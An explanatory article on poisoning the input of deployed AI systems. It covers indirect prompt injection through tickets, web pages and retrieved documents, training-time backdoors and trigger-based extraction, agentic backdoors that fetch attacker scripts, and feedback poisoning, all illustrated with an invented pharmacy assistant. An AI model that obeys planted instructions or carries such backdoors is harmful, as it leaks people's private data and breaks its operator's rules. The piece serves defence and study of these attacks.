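# Poisoning the inbound buffer of a deployed AI system: personal data leaks, content-rule breaches and defences

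## What the inbound buffer is and why a model can be steered through it

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation of it. Companies usually wrap the model in ordinary software that collects material for it (a customer's message, a page from a manual, the result of a database lookup), passes the material to it as one input and acts on the text it returns. The inbound buffer of such a system is all the material collected for the model, whether it is still in a queue or already in the context window (the text, and sometimes images, that the model processes in one call). Someone who gets a few sentences into the buffer can change what the system does without altering the model. In the worst cases, the system reveals a stranger's personal data or writes something its operator has forbidden.

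"Inbound buffer" is not a standard term. Security researchers usually speak of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads on someone else's behalf, or of context poisoning. MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques includes *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which it defines as manipulating the context of an agent's model to influence its responses or actions. (An agent is a system whose model can call tools, such as a search engine or a mail program.) Planted material can also do damage without containing instructions. It may simply be false, as MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* notes. A help article could give the wrong refund limit, for example. Runtime poisoning is the wider term for all these attacks, and means planting data in the buffer of a deployed system so that its model misbehaves. Unlike training-time poisoning, it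 leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, unchanged.

### One request, from arrival to reply

The running example is an invented online pharmacy with a support assistant that reads customers' tickets, looks up order records, retrieves help articles, keeps notes from one session to the next and can send e-mail. One of its content rules forbids dosage advice. If a customer asks how many tablets to take, the assistant should refer them to a pharmacist.

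When a customer submits the web form, the ticket is stored in a queue, where no model has read it yet. When the ticket's turn comes, the software selects what else the model will need. It fetches the order record, searches the help articles for passages that match the ticket (this is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, RAG) and pulls up its notes. Context windows are finite and long inputs cost money, so much of what the system holds never reaches the model. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes Google's agent toolkit as a storage tier followed by a pipeline that compresses, filters and enriches what is stored to produce the compiled context that the model reads. A planted passage has to get through that selection to affect the model.

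The software then converts each item to text. A database row becomes labelled lines, and a web page becomes its source or an extract of it. The converted text can include things a person would not see. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction inside an HTML comment. The browser does not display the comment, so a member of staff who checks the page there would not notice the instruction, but it reaches an agent that receives the page's source.

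Last comes the joining. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the operation as

C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where the components c are the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of affairs and the request. The assembly function A formats each component and concatenates the results, subject to a maximum length. Chat systems add markers that show where a system message, a user's message or a tool result begins. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, though, a chat with all its markers "is still just a sequence of tokens", a token being a word or a piece of one.

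For one ticket, the pharmacy's sequence looks like this:

| Component | Tokens | Share of total | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 800 | 18.2% | The pharmacy |
| Ticket | 300 | 6.8% | Anyone who can reach the web form |
| Order record | 500 | 11.4% | The pharmacy's software, partly from what customers typed |
| Help articles | 2,400 | 54.5% | Staff |
| Notes | 400 | 9.1% | The assistant, from earlier sessions |
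| Total | 4,400 | 100% | |

Suppose an outsider plants a 60-token passage in the ticket. That is two or three sentences, a fifth of the ticket and 1.4% of what the model reads. The ticket is the clearest example of untrusted content, meaning any part of the buffer that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written, but other rows of the table also contain outside text. *"Disregard that!" attacks*, an essay on the problem, points out that shutting out untrusted users does not remove the risk, because any untrusted material carries it, including search results and files on a shared office drive.

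The model reads the 4,400 tokens and produces either a reply or a tool call (a request for the software to look something up or send something). After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide this loop into six steps: the agent receives its prompts, retrieves documents, reasons, generates a tool call, executes it and adds the result to its context. Retrieval and reasoning are optional. The buffer therefore grows during the job, and text that no one at the pharmacy has seen can enter partway through.

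### Why one sequence has no enforced boundary

A share of 1.4% would be negligible in a system that averaged its inputs. A language model does not average them. It produces its output one token at a time, according to the formula

P(Y | C) = ∏ P(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, C)

where Y is the output, yₜ its t-th token and y₍<ₜ₎ the tokens already produced. Every factor depends on the whole of C. Nothing in the expression records that tokens 1 to 800 came from the pharmacy and tokens 1,041 to 1,100 from a stranger. How much a passage counts depends on its content, through the attention mechanism, with which the model computes how much weight each earlier token should have for the next one. Wang and colleagues describe injection as a competition for that weight, in which planted text draws attention away from the system prompt.

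Even the first layer of an ordinary model does not separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that the model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, in the same way for both. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes more generally that the model only predicts the next token and has no concept of instructions or data.

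Role markers act as a boundary only to the extent that the model has been trained to respect them. Software inserts the markers, so an outsider cannot ordinarily write a genuine one. OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages above developer messages, developer messages above user messages, and all of these above tool results. It reports that this training makes models more robust to instructions planted in tool results. But the training only gives the model a preference, and no mechanism prevents a tool result from influencing the output. None could do so completely, because the model has to read the result to use it.

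Experiments have tested how well this preference holds. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation and proposed a way to estimate it. None of the models in that early test, which newer ones have since replaced, separated the two reliably. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied four more recent models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise which role marker surrounded a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five markers so that the probes could not learn from style. They then re-marked the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers had determined how the models represented the text, the probes would have classified it as tool output. Instead, they put the probability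 that it came from a user at 76 to 88% on average, and the probability of tool output never passed 20%.

The probe readings also correlated with behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate was 2% when the planted command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. This is good evidence for the four models, but it does not show how firmly the largest commercial systems encode roles. Outsiders cannot run the same probes on models whose weights are secret.

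### The first full statement of the problem

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first most people took it to mean a user typing commands at a chatbot to get round its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues considered commands written by someone other than the user. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so anyone who can publish text that a system later fetches can steer that system without having access to it.

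The researchers built a test application on OpenAI's models that closely resembles the pharmacy's assistant. It could search, open web pages, read and send e-mail, consult an address book and store notes, but every tool returned material the researchers had prepared. In one demonstration, the model copied part of the planted text into its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which made the planted text take effect again. In another demonstration, a mail assistant forwarded the poisoned message to the user's contacts.

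They also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding text in the comments of a web page open in the browser. The hidden text gave the model little more than the goal of obtaining the user's real name. When a researcher played a journalist, the model made small talk about his work until he gave a name, then offered him a link containing it. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed forbidden text, but not when the same kind of text came from a web page.

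The researchers chose the settings for these demonstrations and reported no success rates. The systems of early 2023 are now out of date, but the weakness remains. Wang and colleagues had collected 37 papers on attacks, 20 of them on the indirect form, when they ended their literature search in October 2025. Chang and colleagues drew on six publicly documented vulnerabilities in deployed systems for their 2026 analysis.

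### The comparison with SQL injection

Engineers tend to compare this problem to SQL injection, and the two are similar. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a query mixes commands with values. If a program pastes a visitor's entry straight into a query, an apostrophe can end the value early, and the database reads the rest of the entry as part of the command. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes a long history of similar faults. One of the oldest was in the American telephone network, where a caller with the right whistle could imitate the operator's control tone.

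Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the values separately. The database never interprets a value as a command, whatever characters it contains. CERT.at knows of no equivalent for language models. The assembled context has no separate channel for values, and ordinary language has no syntax to mark a sentence as data rather than an instruction.

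A deeper difference is that a string's position in SQL determines whether it is a command, while in a document that depends on the reader's task. Chang and colleagues imagine a document with a sentence telling the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user has asked for a summary, the sentence is content to report. If the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence is a legitimate order. A filter that examines only the sentence cannot distinguish these cases. The pharmacy faces this problem every day. A ticket asking for an invoice to go to a new e-mail address is routine if the customer wrote it, but attempted theft if someone else did. The pharmacy cannot remove all instructions from tickets, because the assistant's job is to act on customers' requests.

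People make this mistake too. CERT.at describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing mail to a secretary with a note to handle it. He wanted the secretary to check the mail, but the secretary followed the instructions in it.

David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. The pharmacy's assistant is allowed to read order records and send e-mail, and the outsider is allowed to do neither. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but in his view a language model is "inherently confusable", and operators can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

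That is an expert's judgement about current models, and some researchers are trying to overturn it. *ASIDE* proposes rotating the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions from the start, and reports better separation across several families of open models. Better separation would help against crude injections, but it would not resolve the invoice ticket, which depends on who is asking and what that person is allowed to have.

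### The two harms and how testers count them

Personal data leaks when information about an identifiable person leaves the system and reaches someone with no right to it. The information may leave through a reply, a link or image address, an e-mail or a tool call, each of which is an outward channel. If the planted passage leads the pharmacy's assistant to e-mail another customer's order record to the person who wrote the ticket, an address and the name of a medicine have leaked.

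A policy violation is an output or action that the provider's usage policy, the operator's content rules or the law forbids. If the assistant tells a customer how many tablets to take, it breaks the pharmacy's rule even though no data leaks. An event can be both a leak and a policy violation, since disclosing a medical order is usually unlawful. The two still need separate treatment, because a leak requires private data that the assistant can access and a way to send it out, while bad dosage advice requires only a customer who reads it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 30 covered attacks meant to make a system do or say the wrong thing, and four covered attacks meant to extract confidential data.

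The usual measure for either harm is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's stated goal. If a tester files 200 poisoned tickets and the assistant sends out an order record in six cases, the rate is 3%. But an attacker can file more than one ticket. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 3%, fifty tickets give a 78% chance of at least one leak.

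The success rate depends on the attack as much as on the system. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a planted passage meant to make them upload a private file. Plain commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most of the models, and in 26% on one of the smaller ones, gpt-oss-20b. A reworked passage with the same goal succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts on every model. Benchmarks also differ in the attacks they contain. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine features, such as whether the text is hidden and whether it waits for a condition, and found that 13% of the possible pairings of feature values occur in none of them. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Low rates can also be misleading because, as Wang and colleagues found, many defences score well on existing benchmarks by suppressing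 outside content, including content the agent needs to do its job.

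## How runtime poisoning differs from poisoning the training data

An outsider who wants the pharmacy's order records can put a passage in a ticket and wait a few minutes for the assistant to read it. Or they can start months earlier and publish web pages that the model's developer will collect and train on. Both methods involve leaving text where software will pick it up, but only the second changes the model itself rather than just what it reads.

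### The difference in symbols

Let D be the clean training data and θ the weights that training produces from it, so that θ = Train(D). For an input x, the model's output is f_θ(x). A training-time attacker adds poison P to the data, and training then produces different weights:

θ′ = Train(D ∪ P)

Training on the poisoned data P changes the model's parameters from θ to θ′, so its output for an input x becomes f_θ′(x). This can differ from f_θ(x) for any x, in every product built on the model, including products created after the attacker wrote P.

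A runtime attacker adds a passage p to the input without changing the model's weights θ, so the output changes from f_θ(x) to f_θ(x, p). Once p is out of the buffer, the output is f_θ(x) again, but this does not undo anything the assistant did in the meantime, such as sending an e-mail. If the assistant copied p into its notes, p will return to the buffer when it next reads them.

Training-time attackers often plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger t appears in the input. On ordinary inputs, the poisoned model's output f_θ′(x) stays close to the clean model's output f_θ(x), so testers notice nothing. When the trigger is present, the poisoned model produces the output the attacker wants, f_θ′(x, t). If nobody would type the trigger by accident, the attacker has to plant text twice, first P in the training data and then t in the deployed system's buffer.

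### Access, speed and repair

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the American standards institute NIST, sorts attackers by what they control. An attacker with training data control can insert or modify training examples. One with query access can submit inputs to the running system, and one with resource control can change documents or web pages that the system will read at runtime. An attacker with model control can modify the model's weights, for instance through a public fine-tuning service.

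At the pharmacy, anyone who can open the web form has query access, and anyone who can edit a help article has resource control. Neither kind of access lets them change the model's weights. Someone who publishes web pages has training data control over every model whose developer scrapes those pages, and they don't need to know that the pharmacy exists.

| | Training-time poisoning | Runtime poisoning |
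|---|---|---|
| Example | Web pages teach the model to repeat its context when it meets a trigger | A ticket asks for another customer's order record |
| Access | A site that the developer scrapes | The web form, or a document that the assistant retrieves |
| Amount | Hundreds of documents or more in published pre-training tests | A few sentences |
| Delay | Until the developer trains and releases a model, often months | Minutes |
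| Reach | Potentially every product built on the model | Every job whose buffer contains the passage |
| Detection | Tests on ordinary inputs look normal | The passage is in the logs, if the pharmacy keeps them |
| Removal | Retraining, or further training that may not work | Deleting the passage and all copies of it |
| Who can fix it | The developer | The pharmacy |

Runtime poisoning can still reach many people. A planted sentence in a help article affects every customer whose question retrieves that article. *Thread*, an entry in MITRE's attack catalogue, describes instructions that stay in effect for the rest of a chat thread and affect several users if they share it.

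If the pharmacy suspects a ticket, it can run the job several times with and without the suspect passage and compare the results. To test training data the same way, the developer would have to work out which documents belong to P and then train a second model without them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult. Among other checks, they recommend that dataset publishers supply cryptographic hashes, so that a developer who downloads the listed pages can tell whether someone has since bought an expired domain and replaced its content.

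The pharmacy can delete a poisoned ticket the same afternoon. If the weights of its rented model are poisoned, the pharmacy cannot repair them, but it can change supplier or restrict what the assistant is allowed to do.

### What poisoned training data can achieve

Both harms that concern the pharmacy, leaks and broken content rules, can also come from poisoned training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poison can make a model leak other people's training data. It sets the attack up as a game in which a challenger picks a secret z from a known set of possible values, such as all six-digit codes. The attacker submits a batch of poisoned examples without seeing z. The challenger then trains a model on the clean data, the poison and z together, and the attacker queries the finished model and guesses z.

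Adding 64 poisoned sentences to WikiText, a standard text corpus, cut the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit code from 9,018 to 230. Poisoning also made it easier for an attacker to tell that a particular picture had been in a training set. Eight poisoned images, 0.02% of the data, raised the share of correct identifications from 7% to 59% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Overall, poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data made such attacks 10 to 100 times more effective.

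The poison has to make the model's behaviour depend as much as possible on whether the original target is in the training data. Filling the data with copies of the target would fail, because the model would memorise it whether or not the original was there, and the attacker would learn nothing. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that labels an item by a majority vote of its k nearest neighbours, where k is odd. The attacker adds k − 1 copies of the target, half of them with the wrong label, and one very similar item that also has the wrong label. If the original is in the data, it breaks the tie in favour of the right label. Otherwise the similar item breaks it in favour of the wrong one. Neural networks do not respond so cleanly, but the researchers applied the same principle to them.

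The models of 2022 were small, and the secrets in these experiments came from the training data. This attack cannot reach an order record that the pharmacy's assistant looks up at runtime, because the record was never in the training data, but a backdoor can. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In one attack, which they call context extraction, the poisoned documents imitated chats in which a prompt ended with a trigger and the assistant repeated the prompt word for word. The researchers then gave the models ordinary post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a helpful and harmless chatbot.

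The backdoor survived. When given the trigger, backdoored models with more than a billion parameters repeated more of their prompts than clean models did when given a handwritten extraction request. The test prompts were everyday instructions with nothing confidential in them. But a model that repeats whatever precedes the trigger would presumably repeat an order record too, so an attacker could obtain one just by submitting a ticket that contains the trigger.

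Zhang and colleagues had less success in breaking content rules. They tried to plant a trigger that would make the model comply with harmful requests, but post-training removed any measurable effect on safety. A different attack made models favour one product over another or state a false claim as fact, and this bias persisted through post-training. The attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about the topic would get the slanted answer.

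In Zhang and colleagues' study, a poisoning rate of 0.1% came to 100 million tokens. They considered that feasible because an attacker who timed edits to Wikipedia well could reach up to 0.27% of their training data. Larger models train on more data, however, so poisoning a fixed percentage would take more poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work.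 The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

This backdoor only made the models write gibberish, which leaks nothing, and the models had no post-training afterwards. The study's evidence on content rules comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach than the public web. The researchers suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply it, and say few people have studied how practical this is.

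Hu, Hu and colleagues extended the work to agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so they could change what the backdoor does years after planting it.

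The researchers compared two triggers. The first was a rare string placed in material such as a ticket excerpt or a log file attached to a harmless task. This combines the two kinds of poisoning, with the rule in the weights and the trigger in the buffer. It worked on 10.5% of test prompts for the largest model. The second was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, and it worked on 92.7%. The user's own request supplies this path, so the attacker plants nothing at runtime and a filter that looks for foreign text in the buffer has nothing to find. Both figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The researchers defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

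Their control tests match the formulas above. Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so routine testing would not have exposed them.

The wording of the poison made a large difference. With the file-path trigger, documents that imitated chats worked on 3.2% of prompts at the largest size, while ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact worked on 92.7%. The researchers think that later training on clean chats overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a claim the model has learned as fact. Poison written as ordinary prose is also hard to screen out of training data, because a poisoned commit message or forum answer looks like a normal one.

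These results also limit what one can infer from the figure of 250 documents. In a single run with the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. This was slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, yet the model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Getting an agent to carry out a particular action after full post-training evidently takes more poison than getting a freshly trained model to produce gibberish. Worryingly, success rose with model size in every configuration, but the largest model here had 4 billion parameters, and no one has run the experiment at commercial scale.

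### Whether "data poisoning" covers both

Security bodies use different names for these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues class data poisoning as a training-stage attack, alongside other supply-chain attacks, and indirect prompt injection as a deployment-stage attack. Their index says both can violate a system's integrity, but they distinguish the two by what the attacker controls and when.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, defines data poisoning as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. Including embedding data blurs the boundary between training-data poisoning and runtime poisoning. When the pharmacy indexes its help articles for retrieval, software converts each one into a list of numbers and stores it, but the weights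 of the model that answers customers don't change. LLM04's example scenarios also include an attacker who biases outputs through prompt injection, although prompt injection has its own entry, LLM01, and retrieval systems have another, LLM08. OWASP has a separate list for agents, and *ASI06* (2026), a third-party guide to one of its entries, covers memory and context poisoning.

Applied to the pharmacy, the categories come out roughly as follows.

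| Where the attacker plants text | NIST capability | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that the developer trains on | Training data control | LLM04 |
| The attacker's own ticket | Query access | LLM01 |
| A help article | Resource control | LLM08, LLM01 if it contains instructions, arguably LLM04 |
| The assistant's notes, by way of a ticket | Query access | ASI06 |

MITRE uses the word "poisoning" for runtime attacks, but always with a qualifier such as "context", "thread" or "tool data". The security company Zenity helped MITRE write 14 new entries on agents, including one on context poisoning.

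*Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, a guide from Promptfoo, a company that sells testing tools, defines data poisoning broadly, saying it now covers pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval. This is defensible because a store of help articles can last for years and influence thousands of answers, which makes it more like a training set than a message. With both the store and the training set, someone also has to check where a document came from before adding it.

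The narrow meaning of "data poisoning" is more useful to whoever has to repair the system after an attack, because a change to the weights and a change to the buffer call for different work by different people. The bare term does not show which has been changed. A pharmacy that thinks of data poisoning as a training problem may assume that its supplier is dealing with it, but cleaning a training corpus does nothing about a poisoned ticket. Even OWASP's explanation of why poisoning is an attack on integrity refers only to tampering with training data.

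OWASP's recommendations against poisoning include keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, which the assistant searches during retrieval, so that developers can change the information without retraining the model. This makes the information easier to remove, but it also puts text written by users where the assistant will fetch and read it, so the developer has exchanged a training-time risk for a runtime one.

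### When the buffer becomes training data

Runtime poisoning can become training data poisoning when an operator trains on what its system has read. Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes its model every six months on a log L of closed tickets and replies, so that θ′ = Train(θ, L). A planted passage that had no effect when the assistant first read it can now affect the model through training, so an attacker who submits one through the web form has training data control. Deleting the ticket after training no longer undoes the effect.

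Researchers have noticed the same weakness in other kinds of system. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies robots that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. It argues that attackers can reach the data a deployed robot collects for fine-tuning more easily than the original training data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) studies a network monitor that stores old examples and retrains on them at every update. An attacker who corrupts that store even once influences all later training.

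The usual historical example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. OWASP cites the case in its entry on data poisoning, under MITRE's title "Tay Poisoning". The title may be an overstatement, because users obtained some of the posts by telling the bot to repeat what they said, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and did not explain in its apology how the bot learned from conversations. The case shows that strangers can quickly get a public chatbot to break its operator's rules, but it is weak evidence that users changed Tay's weights.

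The evidence is better for user feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how attackers could draw undesirable answers out of a model and then rate them highly, so that the developer's own training reinforces them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in simulation. Its attacker is an ordinary user who chooses the prompt and rates the reply, but the model writes the reply. The attacker therefore needs prompts to which the model gives the false answer about half the time, because an answer it never gives can't be rewarded, and rewarding one it always gives would barely change the weights.

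The researchers trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of which came from the attacker. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 80.7%. With only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test did not fall meaningfully.

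Poisoning had less effect on open-ended questions. When the researchers asked about the animal or the news without offering a choice of answers, the model answered from what it already knew, even when 40% of the ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the false answer appeared 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. With the standard 10% of ratings poisoned, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback strengthens a habit the model already has more easily than it teaches a new fact. If so, the pharmacy has more reason to worry about an assistant that goes back to giving dosage advice, which most models can do, than about one that learns of an imaginary drug.

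The effect also depended on the training method. Under DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the reported figures were 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. The paper calls these results comparable to the main result, though they look much weaker. Findings on poisoning this stage of training also differ. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which attackers had to control at least 5% of the data, which may be impractical. Commercial developers may also filter ratings in ways that outsiders cannot test.

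Training on tickets also creates a privacy risk, which a pharmacy avoids if it never trains on them. The log contains other customers' names, addresses and medicines, and anyone who files a ticket can add text beside them. The attacker in *Truth Serum* has similar access, and adds text to a training set to make the model leak other data in it. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a current model fine-tuned on customer service records.

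If a deployed system trains on the data it receives, recovering from poisoning begins with finding out where the poisoned data went. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) frames this as identifying which parameters learned from the contaminated data, since a system may contain several models that learn from one another's output. A pharmacy that trains its system on tickets would need a record of which tickets went into each training run, and a copy of the weights from before the first run that used poisoned data.

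## How poisoned data enters the buffer and stays there

A planted passage can get lost when the software collects, selects or converts material for the model, and the model may also ignore it. The hardest of these obstacles depends on the route the attacker takes.

### Messages and tickets

The simplest way to poison the buffer is to send the system a message. At the pharmacy, an attacker can submit a ticket using only the web form, and the software puts it in the buffer because the assistant's job is to answer tickets. The attacker also gets a reply, so they can see what went wrong, reword the ticket and try again.

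The harm a malicious ticket can do depends on the access the assistant has when it reads the ticket. If the assistant can look up only the orders of the customer who wrote in, an attacker's request for someone else's record fails even if the model tries to comply. But if a supervisor later asks the assistant to summarise the week's complaints, the assistant reads the same ticket with the supervisor's wider access, in a job the attacker could not have started.

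Plain commands planted in outside material rarely work on recent models in standard tests. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 such attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated e-mail, banking and travel tasks. Their agent used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and 0.2% of the attacks succeeded without any added defence. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and published, whereas a determined attacker would reword a command that failed. Rewording made a large difference in Ye and colleagues' tests on other models.

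Some companies divide the work among several agents, which adds internal messages to the buffer. The pharmacy might have one agent that sorts tickets and passes a summary to a second agent that answers them. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that agents typically do not authenticate these messages cryptographically and often identify one another only by role descriptions and the context of the conversation. If an outsider's text survives the first agent's summary, the second agent receives it as part of what looks like a task from the first.

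### Web pages and tool results

To reach an agent that browses, the attacker needs to control at least part of a web page, such as a product review or a comment. They then have to wait, without knowing when an agent will read the page, for what task or with which model. The pharmacy's assistant might open a page to check a product recall and find a passage meant for shopping agents.

Whether the model sees the passage depends on how the software converts the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 15,387 instructions to AI systems from public websites. About half were in HTTP headers, lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, which don't reach the model if the software extracts only the page's text. Many others were in comments, data meant for search engines, or text hidden by the page's styling, for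 example by matching the background colour. A person viewing the pages in a browser would have missed 87% of the instructions.

The researchers then picked 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats.

| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction | Produced no usable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
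| A structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format because extraction removes the markup that shows a passage was hidden, so the passage looks like part of the article. The low rates for the two longest formats are partly misleading because these inputs often overflowed the context windows of smaller models, which then failed to complete the task.

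Across all formats, small models followed the instruction in 4.2% of runs, and commercial models with unpublished weights followed it in 0.6%. The commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in a quarter of their runs. In six runs across the whole experiment, however, a model recognised the instruction and still obeyed it.

The planted material was crude, however. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of it, and nearly all of it told the model to drop its task and do something else. The models also only had to summarise a page. Attackers have more reason to write better instructions when the target is an agent with access to tools and private data.

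Text planted on a website can stay there for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction then. Other instructions disappear when a job advertisement expires or a site changes its forms. By January 2026, about a third of the instructions placed in ordinary page elements had gone.

### Retrieved documents

A help article reaches the model only if the retrieval software selects it, so getting a document into the store is not enough. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document P must meet for the system to give a chosen false answer R to a chosen question Q.

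The retrieval condition is that the software fetches P when someone asks Q. The software converts the question and every document T into lists of numbers, using encoders f_Q and f_T, and calculates a similarity score for each document:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

The retriever passes the k highest-scoring documents to the model, so the poisoned document P has to be one of them. The model must also give the false answer R after reading P, which is called the generation condition. Zou and colleagues write P so that the model answers R when P is the only document in the context. They reason that this makes the model more likely to answer R when it reads P alongside other documents too.

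The two conditions can conflict. A document that merely repeats the question would score very high but give the model no answer. One that argues well for the false answer may not resemble the question closely enough for the software to fetch it. The researchers therefore joined two pieces of text, one to get the document fetched and the other to lead the model to the false answer. In the harder of their two settings, the attacker could not read the document store, query the model or use the retrieval software.

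The system gave the false answer to 97% of the targeted questions from one standard question set when the store held five planted documents per question and 2,681,468 genuine documents. The five other methods the researchers tested for comparison all stayed below 70%. The store's size gave little protection because a planted document competes only with the few genuine documents that closely match the same question.

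These results date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. The attacker must also predict the questions and be able to add documents to the store. At five documents per question, covering a hundred questions takes 500 documents. Adding documents is realistic for a store built from Wikipedia, where an earlier study cited by Zou and colleagues estimated that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of articles. At the pharmacy, only staff write help articles, so an outsider would need a staff account, an accomplice, or a source that the pharmacy imports automatically, such as suppliers' leaflets.

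*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduces the number of planted documents to one per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. But the paper introduces a competing attack, so it isn't an independent re-evaluation of PoisonedRAG. It also doesn't show how either attack works on 2026 models.

Training a model to ignore commands in documents does not protect it from a help article that is false but contains no commands. An assistant that repeats a wrong refund limit from such an article is answering from the pharmacy's documents, as its developers intended.

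### Forged structure

Attackers can also mislead an agent about where a piece of text came from. Software usually gives the model records with labelled fields. In a record of an e-mail, the mail system supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. Choi and colleagues call the first kind of content trusted data, D_T, and the second kind untrusted data, D_U. In a conventional injection, the model treats the attacker's text D_A as part of its instructions I. In what they call agent data injection, the model treats D_A as part of the trusted data:

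LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

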